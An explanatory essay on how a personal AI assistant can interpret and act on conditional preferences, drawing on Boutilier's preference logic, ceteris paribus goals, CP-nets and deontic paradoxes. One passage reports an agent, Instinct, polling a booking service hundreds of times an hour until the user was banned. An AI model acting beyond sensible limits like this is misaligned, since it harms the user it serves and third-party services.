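# From "If It Rains, Take an Umbrella" to Action: How a Personal AI Assistant Should Act on Conditional Preferences

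## What a conditional preference leaves undecided

A conditional preference is a wish that holds under a condition, such as tea if there's no coffee, an aisle seat if the flight is long, or an umbrella if it's raining. People often give each other such instructions and rarely have to explain them. A personal AI assistant, a program that acts for one person across their calendar, messages and accounts, receives many of its instructions in this form and has to work out from each one what to do or not do. AI researchers worked on this problem in the early 1990s, long before such assistants existed. In the last two years, others have begun to measure how well language models handle it.

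A user has told an assistant three things: "no umbrella, normally", "an umbrella if it's raining" and "no umbrella if I'm driving". One morning, the sky is grey but no rain has fallen yet, and the user leaves in ten minutes. The assistant can send one reminder. Should it tell the user to take the umbrella or to leave it?

The three sentences don't settle what the assistant should do. "If it's raining" could refer to rain at the front door or to rain at any point before the user gets home. Even with the meaning clear, two of the sentences conflict on a wet day when the user takes the car, and the assistant needs some way to tell which one to follow. It also has to judge whether the condition holds, since clouds are only evidence of rain. And it has to know which facts are controllable, meaning that it can make them true or false by its own action. It can't control the weather, but it may be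 able to change the journey by ordering a taxi, in which case the umbrella hardly matters. If the forecast gives even odds of rain and the user isn't answering messages, the assistant still has to choose between sending a reminder and not sending one.

A user who states a conditional preference won't have thought of every case, such as a morning with a gale that would turn any umbrella inside out, or the day a borrowed umbrella has to go back to its owner. The preference will also be irrelevant to some tasks. For example, a user who hates carrying umbrellas may ask for a packing list for a parent's trip to a rainy city, and the parent may not share that dislike. A stored preference is applicable if it should shape the current task, and even a genuine preference can be inapplicable.

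### Worlds, rankings and defaults

Most of the theory on these questions starts from possible worlds. A possible world is one way things could be, with every relevant fact fixed as true or false. If only the rain and the umbrella matter, there are four worlds. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number, so adding the car makes eight.

A preference ordering ranks the worlds from most to least wanted by the user, with ties allowed. Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, sets out such a ranking for rain, clouds and an umbrella. A normality ordering ranks the same worlds from most to least expected, and in this example it usually rains when it's cloudy. On a cloudy morning four worlds remain open:

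| World, given clouds | Place in the user's preferences | How expected |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, no umbrella | First | Less |
| Rain, umbrella | Second | More |
| Dry, umbrella | Third | Less |
| Rain, no umbrella | Fourth | More |

(The user's own sentences fix less than this. They put "dry, no umbrella" at the top, and they put rain with an umbrella above rain without one. Whether a needless umbrella is worse than a wet day under a useful one is Boutilier's addition.)

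The assistant needs both columns. If it used only the preferences, it would aim for the first row and tell the user to leave the umbrella, which would make sense if the user could prevent the rain. Boutilier uses the example to show that although the best cloudy world is a dry one, the agent should expect rain and act accordingly. Among the worlds with rain, the one with the umbrella is better.

"If it's cloudy, it will rain" is a default, a rule that normally holds but that one sets aside when there is contrary information. If a reliable forecast of a dry day arrives at 7:31, the assistant drops the conclusion that it will rain but keeps the rule for the next cloudy morning. Conclusions drawn from defaults are defeasible, which means that further facts or a more specific statement can override them. In classical logic, by contrast, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after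 another premise is added.

Wishes are defeasible too. The user prefers no umbrella by default, prefers one when it rains, and prefers none when driving. In Boutilier's business example, a preference for delivering parts within 24 hours is overridden when the customer's account is past due, unless the customer is important enough. The user's third sentence, "no umbrella if I'm driving", doesn't mention rain, but it would add nothing unless the user meant it for rainy days, since the umbrella already stays at home on dry ones. Read that way, it applies when it is raining and the user is driving, so it is more specific than the sentence about rain.

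Asking the user to rank every possible world is impractical. According to Boutilier, calibrating the preferences completely takes at least as many questions as there are worlds, and twenty yes-or-no facts make more than a million worlds. People state conditional preferences instead, which are convenient because each one constrains many worlds at once. But each also leaves the order of other worlds open, so the assistant on the cloudy morning has to work out part of the ranking itself.

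### Two readings that fail

Whether a user wants an umbrella when it rains is a fact about the user, and it doesn't depend on whether it is raining now. The "if" of elementary logic is the obvious way to give a computer the sentence "if it's raining, an umbrella", but it doesn't capture this fact. In elementary logic, "if R then U" is false only when R is true and U is false, so it is true on every dry day, whether or not U is true. "If R then not U" is also true on every dry day.

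Exceptions do more damage. Let R stand for rain, U for taking the umbrella and D for driving, and write the three sentences down as plain logic:

1. not U
2. if R then U
3. if R and D, then not U

The first two sentences together imply that R is false, so the assistant would conclude from the user's dislike of umbrellas that it isn't raining. The word "normally" may be a reason to leave the first sentence off the list, but removing it doesn't solve the problem. If it rains on a day when the user drives, the second sentence implies U and the third implies not U. The assistant can keep both sentences only by concluding that the user never drives in the rain. The conflict arises because this kind of "if" allows one to infer "if R and D, then U" from "if R then U", for any D. A conditional that follows this rule can't have exceptions, so the user would have to include every exception in the condition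 beforehand (if it's raining and I'm not driving and there's no gale and so on). People don't do this, and no one could list every exception.

The sentences can instead be read as describing the user's ranking of possible worlds. Boutilier writes I(B|A), read "ideally B, given A", when B is true in all the most preferred worlds where A is true. Suppose the user ideally has no umbrella, but ideally has one given rain. Then the user has no umbrella in the most preferred worlds overall and has one in the most preferred rainy worlds, so none of the most preferred worlds overall is rainy. This implies only that the user would like it to be dry, which is a harmless conclusion.

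The other simple reading is a fixed rule to take the umbrella whenever it rains. Several current products store instructions this way. Google's help page for its personal agent, *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, gives an example in which the condition is "When my flight is delayed" and the task is to notify the user and propose a new itinerary. A fixed rule works well for that sort of instruction because a computer can detect the delay, and an unwanted notification wastes just a few seconds of the user's time.

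Treating the umbrella preference as a rule quickly causes problems. On the grey morning, the rule doesn't apply until it rains, when the user is already out in the street. On the wet drive, two rules apply and require opposite actions. If the umbrella is lost, the rule requires something impossible and includes no fallback. Boutilier accepts "If A, do B" as a rough gloss on a conditional preference, but warns that the agent may be able to change A, which can be better than doing B, and that doing B is often not enough because other preferences bear on the same situation. In the umbrella example, the user also wants to be on time.

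The fixed rule relies on a step that logicians call detachment, which infers "B is wanted now" from "if A, then B is wanted" and "A is true". This step usually gives the right answer, but Boutilier refuses to make it a law of the logic. If rain alone always made the umbrella wanted, then the umbrella would be both wanted and unwanted when the user drives in the rain, and the exception would be lost again. Detachment therefore has to be a default that the assistant applies when nothing more specific overrides it.

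Designers can have users make the rule more detailed. OpenClaw is a personal agent first published in November 2025. Its documentation page *Standing orders* recommends that, for each program of work, users write down what the agent may do, what triggers it, what needs the owner's approval, and when to stop and ask. One sample order, for processing financial transactions, has the agent raise an immediate alert for any single item over $500 and ask the owner about any transaction it can't recognize. These additions are sensible, but they cover only the cases the user thought of. In all other cases the agent has to ask, which works as long as the owner is there to answer.

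### From fixed goals to preferences

In the planning systems that dominated AI through the 1980s, a designer gave the program a description of the present state and a goal, and the program searched for actions leading from one to the other. Such a goal sorts outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, complained that it therefore gives a planner no basis for choosing among plans that all succeed, and "no guidance whatever when no such plans can be found". Their example is the hungry monkey of the planning textbooks, whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it gets bananas differ in how long it took, how good the bananas are and whether it slipped on a peel, and many of them are worse than having no bananas.

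The neglect went beyond planning. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman observed in *A Logic of Relative Desire* (1991) that many people had proposed formal accounts of rational belief, but rational desire had attracted little attention.

Wellman and Doyle's remedy was to define goals in terms of preferences. On their definition, a proposition is a goal if any outcome where it holds is at least as good as the outcome where it doesn't hold but everything else is the same. Because this comparison is ceteris paribus, "all else being equal", a goal of having bananas no longer implies that every outcome with bananas beats every outcome without them. One of their examples is close to the umbrella case. Someone prefers being out of the rain to being in it, prefers a dog without fleas, and prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. Staying out of the rain and having a dog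 without fleas are both goals. Wearing the raincoat isn't a goal, and neither is going without it, because which one the person prefers depends on whether they are out in the rain.

Wellman and Doyle saw several ways around this problem but left a full treatment of them aside. One is to use a more fundamental goal, such as being dry. Another is to build the condition into the goal, such as "either I'm not out in the rain or I'm wearing a raincoat". This is equivalent to the logical "if", so an exception for driving would cause the same problem as before. The third is to state the goal conditionally, comparing only outcomes in which it rains.

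Three years later, Boutilier made the conditional preference the basic notion and had the agent derive its goals from it. The agent was already an assistant, expected to act in the interests of a user who had somehow communicated some wishes. An agent told to have two parts at a certain place by 5 p.m. is stuck if it can't find one of them. If the instruction is backed by a ranking of possible worlds, the agent can look for the best outcome still within reach, perhaps one part on time or a different pair of parts. Boutilier also defended telling an agent what one wants rather than leaving it to learn, because nobody wants to sit through hundreds or thousands of trials before the agent is useful. But the theory deals mainly with one decision at a time, and current assistants keep a user's wishes for months.

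### What assistants now store and do

Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* describes a personal AI agent as a system that understands a user's goal, plans the steps and carries them out through connected applications. Meta released one of the most popular, Muse, in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it sends email, books travel, fills in forms and negotiates for the user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It also makes unprompted suggestions and acts on details the user mentioned only once, such as friends' dietary restrictions when it sends dinner invitations. It checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. In October, the Hindustan Times reported in *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* that more than 10 million people had downloaded Muse in little over a month. The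 company behind Instinct, a rival agent, reports that about 40% of Instinct's users connect a credit card within three weeks.

So a misread "if" can now lose the user money or goodwill. The Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* recounts how Instinct checked the booking service Resy for restaurant tables for a New York venture capitalist "hundreds of times every hour of the day", until Resy banned the user. The user would presumably have set a limit if the possibility had come to mind.

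*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), distinguishes explicit preferences, which the user states, from implicit ones, which the agent infers from behavior. These systems keep both kinds. Explicit preferences tend to be more informative but scarcer. Some preferences concern the assistant's own conduct. In an example from *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user may let the assistant act alone on work tasks but want to approve any message to family. This is a conditional preference, just like the one about the umbrella.

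A standing instruction is a preference that a user states once and means to govern later tasks, and how the assistant records it matters. In the design that OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes, the agent keeps stable preferences in a small text file that it loads at the start of each session. The page says to write them as imperative directives, with no date or status attached. For notes that affect later actions, it recommends recording the condition under which they apply and when they expire, but it doesn't require this for every memory.

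Retrieving a preference doesn't settle whether to use it. *HabitusMem* (2026), which proposes a different kind of memory, criticizes the common method of retrieval by similarity for not separating applicable, current preferences from the rest. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight recent models a stored preference and two situations, only one of which called for it. When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs. If a user once said "no umbrella, normally", their assistant may well begin every session by reading "Don't suggest an umbrella" and then leave one off the parent's packing list.

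## Deciding what the sentence means

Before an assistant can act on "an umbrella if it's raining", it has to decide what the sentence implies about the user's ranking of possible worlds. All sensible interpretations usually lead to the same advice, but they differ when the user has a car, when only part of a wish can come true, or when two wishes compete. Logicians and AI researchers have worked out at least five readings of "I want B if A". In the table, an A-world is a possible world in which A is true.

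| Reading | What has to be true of the user's ranking |
|---|---|
| Ideal | B is true in all the best A-worlds |
| Strict | Every A-world with B is better than every A-world without B |
| Expected | B is true in the best of the worlds that have A and also whatever A normally brings with it |
| Ceteris paribus | Of any two A-worlds that differ only in B, the one with B is better |
| Normal-case | The best of the most normal worlds with A and B are better than the best of the most normal worlds with A and without B |

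### The ideal reading and the drive in the rain

The ideal reading, Boutilier's I(B|A), constrains only the top of the ranking. If a user wants an aisle seat on long flights, then the best long flights all have an aisle seat. Lower in the ranking, a window seat with extra legroom may rank above a cramped aisle seat. If A is possible, a user can't ideally want both B and not-B given A, but may ideally want neither.

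Boutilier captures indifference with a second notion, toleration, which lets an assistant distinguish what the user doesn't care about from what the user doesn't want. T(B|A), "B is tolerable given A", is true when I(not B|A) is false, that is, when at least one of the best A-worlds has B in it. If some of the best long flights have an aisle seat on the left of the plane and others have one on the right, the user tolerates both sides, and the assistant can take whichever is free.

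This reading allows exception after exception without contradiction, because each added condition narrows the set of worlds, and the best worlds in the smaller set need not be among the best in the larger one.

The trouble starts with a user who says these three things:

- I want an umbrella if it's raining.
- I don't want an umbrella if I drive in the rain.
- When it's raining, I'd rather drive.

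Many people could say all three and mean them. Write R for rain, U for having the umbrella and D for driving. As ideal preferences, the sentences become I(U|R), I(not U|R and D) and I(D|R), and they contradict each other:

1. By I(D|R), the user drives in every one of the best rainy worlds. Take any one of these worlds.
2. No rainy world is better than this one, so no world in which the user drives in the rain is better either. It is therefore one of the best worlds of driving in the rain.
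3. By I(not U|R and D), the user has no umbrella in it.
4. By I(U|R), the user has an umbrella in it, since it is one of the best rainy worlds.

Dropping the third sentence removes the contradiction, but the first two still imply I(not D|R), that the user would ideally walk when it rains. This follows because if the user were driving in any of the best rainy worlds, steps 2 to 4 would apply to that world again. A preference for walking is an odd result from two sentences about umbrellas, and Boutilier asks whether anyone intends it.

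According to Boutilier, the sentence about the umbrella is at fault. A user who would rather drive in the rain, and who doesn't want an umbrella in the car, wants the umbrella only when on foot. The accurate statement is I(U|R and not D). It fits a ranking of the rainy worlds in which driving without an umbrella comes first, walking with one comes second, and the other two combinations come below. Yet "I want my umbrella if it's raining" doesn't sound like a mistake when this user says it. Boutilier's explanation is that the user usually can't drive to work, so a rainy morning is normally a morning on foot, and the user leaves that part of the condition unsaid.

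### Reading the normal case into the condition

On the expected reading, the assistant fills in what the sentence leaves unsaid. It starts from A, adds everything that is normally true when A is true, keeps only the facts it can't influence, and asks what is best given those. Boutilier writes this as I(B|UI({A})), where UI({A}) is the set of facts it keeps. If the user normally doesn't drive when it rains, and the assistant can't change that, then UI({R}) contains both "it's raining" and "the user isn't driving". In the best worlds where both are true, the user has the umbrella. The other two sentences can still be read as ideal preferences, and all three are now consistent.

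Boutilier points out that an agent can also run this inference backwards and learn a default from a stated preference. Suppose the assistant knows that the user would rather drive in the rain and wouldn't want an umbrella in the car, but doesn't know how often the user drives. The user then says "an umbrella if it's raining." If the user normally drove when it rained, the sentence would be false, because the best expected worlds would have no umbrella. If rain had no bearing on driving, the assistant would have to consider every rainy world, and the sentence would again be false, because in the best of those the user drives without an umbrella. The sentence is true only if the user normally walks when it rains, so the assistant can conclude that they do.

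The drawback is that the meaning of the sentence now depends on defaults, and the user's may differ from the assistant's. A user who bought a car last month may no longer expect to walk on rainy mornings, while the assistant still assumes they will, based on a year of calendar entries.

*Hidden Uncertainty in the Logical Representation of Desires* (Lang, van der Torre and Weydert, 2003) uses the same two orderings as Boutilier, preference and normality, but interprets desires differently. Its normal-case reading compares the best of the most normal worlds that have A and B with the most normal worlds that have A but lack B. Lang's slide talk *Logical representation of preference & nonmonotonic reasoning* has an example that shows why one might want this reading. Someone has no ticket to Rome or Amsterdam. They would like a ticket to Rome and they would like a ticket to Amsterdam, but they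 wouldn't like to have both.

These wishes are inconsistent as ideal preferences, because if the best worlds all include a Rome ticket and all include an Amsterdam ticket, they all include both. The expected reading doesn't help, because it's normal to have neither ticket. If the assistant holds that fixed, it rules out every world with a ticket, so there are none left to want. If it doesn't, because it can buy tickets, the wishes are inconsistent again.

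On the normal-case reading, the wishes are consistent. In the most normal worlds where the person has a Rome ticket, they have no Amsterdam ticket, and in the most normal worlds where they have no Rome ticket, they have neither. One ticket is better than none, so they want the Rome ticket, and they want the Amsterdam ticket for the same reason. They don't want both, because having both is worse than having neither. An assistant that follows this reading would buy one ticket and then compare again. If it had bought the Rome ticket, it would stop, because a second ticket would make things worse.

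The three sentences about rain are also consistent on this reading, and none of them needs special treatment, provided that the user normally walks in the rain with or without an umbrella. But if people without an umbrella on a rainy day are normally in cars, then the most normal rainy worlds without an umbrella are ones where the user drives. The user prefers those to walking under an umbrella, so "an umbrella if it's raining" is false. The normal-case reading treats whether the user has an umbrella as evidence about the rest of the day, which can make the sentence false even when the user's wish was only about keeping dry.

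### Every case, or only matched pairs

The ideal, expected and normal-case readings apply only to the best worlds of some kind, while the strict and ceteris paribus readings apply throughout the ranking.

Boutilier describes a strict preference as a desire for something "at all costs", and gives the example of a customer whose deliveries must be on time whatever else happens. This reading is far too strong for the umbrella sentence, because it ranks every rainy world with an umbrella above every rainy world without one. An hour's walk under an umbrella would then be better than a dry ride in a friend's car.

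Users also can't have many strict preferences at once. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, prove this for a version that allows ties. Suppose that every high-paying job is at least as good as every low-paying one, and that every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours. Then a high-paying job with long hours is at least as good as a low-paying job with short hours because of the pay, and the reverse is true because of the hours, so the two jobs are equally good. A user who prefers the high-paying job can't add that preference without contradicting the first two. However many independent wishes a user has, the ranking has at most three levels, for outcomes that satisfy all of the wishes, some of them or none. Boutilier's strict preference excludes ties, so under it two independent wishes contradict each other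 unless one takes priority.

Doyle and Wellman's remedy is to compare outcomes only when they are the same in other respects. People often speak this way. The philosopher Hansson once told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant only that it would be better than a square table of about the same height, wood, finish and price.

The goals that Wellman and Doyle defined in 1991 are ceteris paribus wishes of this kind. A set of such goals implies that outcome A is at least as good as outcome B only if A meets every goal that B meets and the two are the same in every respect the goals don't cover. When two goals conflict, the goals alone don't determine which should take priority. Achieving a goal also doesn't always leave the user better off, because an action that changes one feature of the world usually changes others too.

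The reading also depends on which features are used to describe the world. Suppose the list contains rain, the umbrella and whether the user arrives wet. "All else being equal" then means holding wetness fixed, so the assistant has to compare arriving dry with an umbrella to arriving dry without one. Anyone who finds umbrellas a nuisance prefers the second, even in the rain, because the comparison leaves out the umbrella's benefit of keeping the user dry. Wellman and Doyle found the same effect with a raincoat. Wearing it isn't a goal under the natural list of features, but it is under another list they constructed to describe the same outcomes. An assistant's list comes from its designers or from the fields of a booking form, and the user may never see it.

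### CP-nets

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) develops ceteris paribus wishes into a structure that a computer can work with. A CP-net, short for conditional preference network, is a graph with one node for each feature, or variable, that the user cares about. For each variable, the user names its parents, which are the other variables that affect their preference about it, and an arrow runs from each parent to the variable. The user then fills in a preference table that ranks the variable's values for every combination of its parents' values, all else being equal.

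Suppose an assistant is booking a trip to a meeting in another city, and the user has given it these preferences:

| Variable | Parent | Preference table |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | None | Train over plane |
| Departure | Transport | If train, morning over evening; if plane, evening over morning |
| Seat | Departure | If morning, aisle over window; if evening, window over aisle |

The user's five comparisons cover eight possible bookings. The gap between comparisons and outcomes grows quickly with the number of variables. With 20 two-valued variables that have at most two parents each, the tables need at most 80 comparisons to cover about a million outcomes.

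The assistant can find the best outcome in time proportional to the number of variables. It goes through the graph from parents to children and sets each variable to its preferred value, given what it has already chosen. Boutilier and colleagues call this the forward sweep. Here it selects the train, then a morning departure, then an aisle seat. If some values are already settled, the assistant keeps them and sets only the rest. When no trains are running, for example, it starts from the plane and selects an evening departure and a window seat.

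To prove that the sweep works, we can start from any booking that fits the settled values and go through the variables in the same order, changing each one to its preferred value given its parents. Each change either improves the booking or leaves it as it was. We always end at the booking that the sweep selects, so that booking is at least as good as any other that fits the settled values.

Boutilier and colleagues describe a use of the sweep that resembles an assistant's work. In a system for displaying medical records, a CP-net represents a physician's preferences about how to present scans, graphs and notes. When a reader zooms in on a scan, the system fixes that choice and repeats the sweep to rearrange everything else.

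A user who says only that the right seat depends on the departure time may not notice that a CP-net also makes the departure time matter more than getting the right seat. Suppose only window seats are left. The sweep still selects the morning train, now with a window seat. The evening train with a window seat would match the user's wish about evening seats, but the two bookings differ only in departure time, and the user prefers mornings when going by train. In general, violating a preference about a parent is worse than violating a preference about its child, which Boutilier and colleagues call somewhat surprising.

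### Why comparing two bookings is hard

The sweep finds the best booking when the constraints only fix the values of some variables. But real availability can also rule out combinations of values, leaving, say, only an evening train with an aisle seat and an evening flight with a window seat. The assistant then needs to know whether the user's tables make one better than the other. Boutilier and colleagues call this a dominance query.

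To show that booking A is better than booking B, the assistant looks for a way to turn B into A by changing one variable at a time, where each change is an improvement according to the tables. Boutilier and colleagues call this an improving flipping sequence. Any such sequence proves that A is better than B, and in a CP-net without cycles, this can be proved only if such a sequence exists.

In the example, the evening train with an aisle seat violates the preferences about departure and seat, while the evening flight with a window seat violates only the preference about transport. Departure and seat both rank below transport, but the tables don't show whether violating two lower-ranked preferences is worse than violating one higher-ranked preference. No path leads from either booking to the other, so the assistant has to ask the user or use other information.

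Even when a path exists, it can be awkward to find. The evening train with an aisle seat is better than a morning flight with a window seat, and the proof takes three changes:

1. Change the window seat to an aisle seat, which is an improvement because the departure is in the morning.
2. Change the morning departure to the evening, which is an improvement because the user is flying.
3. Change the plane to the train, which is always an improvement.

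If the assistant changes the plane to the train first, it can't reach the booking in question. On a morning train, moving to the evening is no longer an improvement, and the only improvement left leads to the best booking of all instead. If it changes the departure first, it can no longer justify the aisle seat. With three variables the assistant can try every order, but with many variables there are too many orders to try.

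The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph. Boutilier and colleagues prove the following results for two-valued variables, assuming a fixed limit on the number of parents:

| Shape of the graph | Difficulty of a dominance query |
|---|---|
| Tree, with at most one parent for each variable | Time grows with the square of the number of variables |
| Polytree, with no loops even if one ignores the direction of the arrows | Polynomial time |
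| At most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
| Several directed paths between variables, but at most polynomially many | NP-complete |

Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Boutilier and colleagues leave open whether the problem is even harder for acyclic graphs in general. If the number of parents is unlimited, the shortest path between two outcomes can be exponentially long.

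*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008) shows how hard it is to reason with CP-nets whose graphs may contain cycles. Its example is a diner who prefers red wine with meat and meat with red wine, and who likewise pairs white wine with fish. Each choice depends on the other. These preferences are consistent, but no acyclic CP-net produces them. With cycles allowed, dominance queries are PSPACE-complete, meaning that they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Checking whether the user's statements are consistent is also PSPACE-complete. Acyclic CP-nets don't need this check because they are always consistent.

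An assistant can often avoid dominance queries. To list bookings for the user, it needs only an order that never puts a booking above one that is better according to the tables. Boutilier and colleagues show how to build such an order for an acyclic network in time proportional to the number of variables times the square of the number of bookings. The order may rank two bookings in a way the user never chose, so it is safe for displaying options but a poor basis for buying one without asking.

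### Is "all else being equal" too strong?

Boutilier objected to the ceteris paribus reading before CP-nets were introduced. On that reading, if a user wants B given A, B makes things better in every circumstance where A holds. Boutilier calls this condition very strong and "probably rarely applicable". On the ideal reading, B makes things better "all else being *normal*", and the user can leave exceptions unmentioned.

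The example of driving in the rain supports the objection. Taken ceteris paribus, "an umbrella if it's raining" covers every pair of rainy worlds that differ only in the umbrella, including pairs in which the user is driving. It therefore contradicts "no umbrella if I drive in the rain", even before the user has said they like taking the car. A CP-net can represent what the user wants, but only if driving is a parent of the umbrella variable, so someone has to think of the exception beforehand. Tan and Pearl had given conditional desires a ceteris paribus meaning, but in *Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994) they responded to this kind of problem by revising their account so that more specific desires could override general ones.

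Boutilier and colleagues themselves describe a second difficulty, which arises with indifference. Suppose a user says, "I don't mind whether I take the train or the plane, but I'd like to leave in the morning if it's the train and in the evening if it's the plane." This sounds ordinary, but the ceteris paribus reading makes it contradictory. The morning train is better than the evening train, which is as good as the evening plane, which is better than the morning plane, which is as good as the morning train, so the morning train is better than itself. The ideal reading avoids this because the morning train and the evening plane can share first place. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating transport and departure time as one variable, or using a network with a cycle.

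One advantage of the ceteris paribus reading is that it still gives advice when things have already gone wrong. Suppose the user wants an aisle seat and a vegetarian meal, and the airline has run out of vegetarian meals. No remaining world is among the best, so the ideal reading implies nothing about the seat. On the ceteris paribus reading, the aisle is still better. Lang calls this failure of the ideal reading the "drowning effect" and gives the example of someone who likes dessert, and who also likes coffee after dinner, but only with cigarettes. When the cigarettes run out, the wish for coffee should lapse, but the wish for dessert lapses too. System Z, which Boutilier uses to complete a partial ranking, doesn't fix this on its own.

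Another gain, according to Lang, is that adding a statement to a set of ceteris paribus preferences never removes an earlier conclusion, which is true of almost none of the other languages in the talk. An assistant that has told the user "you prefer this flight to that one" won't have to take it back because of a later remark about hotels. But if the later remark is an exception to an earlier statement, the two contradict each other, and the assistant has to edit the table.

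Boutilier came to accept part of this view. In *Reasoning with Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, Boutilier et al. (1999) call the representation compact and "arguably natural". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* still presents CP-nets as a balance between expressive power and efficient computation.

Considering how the assistant got the sentence resolves much of the disagreement. A CP-net is the result of an interview in which the user has to say what each preference depends on, so the main exceptions come up before any comparison. After such an interview, "all else being equal" fairly describes what the user has agreed to. A user who types a sentence into a chat on the way out the door hasn't been through that interview, so the assistant should expect unstated exceptions.

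### Clues to the intended reading

Phrases such as "must", "never" and "whatever happens" point to a strict preference, but the stakes are often a better guide than the words. "No peanuts if Sam is coming" has no emphatic words, but if Sam has an allergy, the assistant shouldn't include peanuts to make the menu cheaper. Conversely, a number such as "under 500 euros" can make a preference look stricter than it is. In Lang's example of travel preferences, the limit for Brazil is 500 euros in June and 750 in December. We would need evidence to know how firmly people hold to the prices they state.

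The ideal reading fits when the user says "ideally" or "best of all", or when the conversation is early in planning and nearly everything is still open. It also fits a wish that comes with a fallback, such as "tea if you can't get coffee", because the user has already said what to do if the best outcome is unavailable.

Comparatives favour the ceteris paribus reading, especially when the user is looking at options that are alike in most ways. Someone who says "I'd rather have the aisle" when choosing between two seats on the same flight is comparing options that differ in little else. The same words in a general conversation about travel are weaker evidence for this reading, because the alternatives might also differ in price, airline and time.

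Requests for changes to the present situation fit the normal-case reading, particularly when the user makes them separately. If a user says on Monday that they'd like a weekend in Rome and on Wednesday that they'd like a weekend in Amsterdam, they're probably assuming in each case that the other trip isn't happening. The assistant should check again before booking the second trip.

The expected reading is usually right for standing instructions about routine events. A user who says "remind me about the umbrella if it's raining" has a typical rainy morning in mind and leaves out whatever is always true of such mornings. The assistant can test for this by combining the sentence with what it already knows. If the ideal reading implies that the user likes walking in the rain, and everything else suggests the opposite, the user has probably left out a condition. The assistant could settle this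 by asking, "If you could get a lift when it rains, would you still want the umbrella?"

All of these clues depend on the user's words or their context, and an assistant can easily lose both. If it stores preferences as imperatives, as OpenClaw's documentation recommends, "I'd rather have the aisle", "ideally an aisle seat" and "I must have an aisle seat because of my knee" could all become "Book aisle seats". If the last aisle seat later costs $200 more than a window seat, only the original wording would help the assistant decide whether to pay.

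## Finding the preference that governs the case

Once the assistant has decided what each of the user's sentences means, it has to work out which one to follow today. Suppose it's raining and the user is getting into the car. "No umbrella, normally", "an umbrella if it's raining" and "no umbrella if I'm driving" all apply, and the assistant should follow the one about driving. People see this at once, but a program needs a procedure for it, and the obvious one fails. Assume for now that the assistant knows the relevant facts for certain and can't change them.

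### Doing without a law of detachment

The obvious procedure is detachment, in which the assistant concludes that a conditional wish applies now because its condition is true. If detachment were a law of logic, the umbrella would be both wanted and unwanted on the rainy drive, so detachment can hold only by default.

The assistant can safely conclude that the user ideally has B if the user ideally has A, and ideally has B given A. A is true in all the most preferred worlds, so these are also the most preferred A-worlds, and B is true in all of those. Boutilier calls this inference preferential detachment, and calls the unsafe step factual detachment. But preferential detachment only derives wishes from other wishes, without using facts such as the actual weather.

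That looks like a serious gap. In 1983 the philosophers Barry Loewer and Marvin Belzer objected that David Lewis's logic of conditional obligation, which has the same structure as Boutilier's logic of preference, had "no way of inferring actual obligations from conditional ones". An assistant using such a logic would know what the user wants in every kind of weather but couldn't infer what the user wants today.

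Boutilier replies that the assistant can reach one without the law. It takes everything it knows about the situation, finds the most preferred worlds in which all of that is true, and checks what else is true in all of them. In symbols, it finds every B such that I(B|KB), where KB (for "knowledge base") is everything it knows. If at 7:30 it knows only that it's raining, it considers the best rainy worlds, finds an umbrella in all of them and sends the reminder. At 7:40 the user writes that they're taking the car. The assistant now considers the best worlds with rain and driving, finds no umbrella in any of them, and withdraws its advice. No contradiction arises, because at each moment the assistant considers all the facts together instead of applying each sentence separately.

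The answers describe the best worlds, and an assistant shouldn't treat each one as a separate instruction. If the user ideally has A, then the user ideally has "A or B" for any B. Boutilier, in *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, gives the example that an obligation to help someone implies an obligation to help them or kill them. Similarly, if the user ideally catches the 9:00 train, then they ideally catch the train or miss the meeting. An assistant that took the easier option and let the user miss the meeting would have misunderstood this, because it has to aim for one of the best worlds as a whole.

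### When the best is already out of reach

The same method deals with wishes about what to do after something has gone wrong. The standard test case is Chisholm's paradox, named after the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1963. In Loewer and Belzer's version:

- Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother.
- If she buys the ticket, she ought to call to say she's coming.
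- If she doesn't buy the ticket, she ought not to call.
- She doesn't buy the ticket.

Arabella ought to buy the ticket, and she ought to call if she buys it, so by preferential detachment she ought to call. But she hasn't bought the ticket, and she ought not to call if she hasn't, so by factual detachment she ought not to call. A logic with both kinds of detachment therefore makes this ordinary story contradictory. Boutilier notes that no extension of standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can have both as laws.

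In Boutilier's logic, the first three sentences describe a ranking of worlds. Those where Arabella buys the ticket and calls rank highest, those where she does neither rank lower, and those where she calls without having bought a ticket rank lower still. "Ideally, Arabella calls" and "Given the facts, she ideally doesn't call" are both true and don't conflict, because she calls in all the best worlds overall but doesn't call in the best worlds without a ticket.

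If Arabella had told an assistant all this in advance and the last train had left, the assistant should not call her grandmother. If it had worked out "call grandmother" from the first two wishes and saved that conclusion without the reasons for it, it would call to announce a visit that wasn't going to happen.

### Facts that make no difference

Boutilier's reply to Loewer and Belzer works well when the assistant knows one or two facts, but it can fail to determine what the assistant should do when it knows more. In Boutilier's example, a workshop wants blemished parts painted, and a certain part is blemished. In the best worlds where the part is blemished, it gets painted, so the agent should paint it. Then the agent learns that the part is going to a particular warehouse. Intuitively, the agent should still paint it. But the agent now has to consider the best worlds where the part is blemished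 and bound for that warehouse, and the workshop's one wish doesn't determine whether the part gets painted in those worlds. The logic allows the warehouse to be an exception, just as driving is an exception to the wish for an umbrella.

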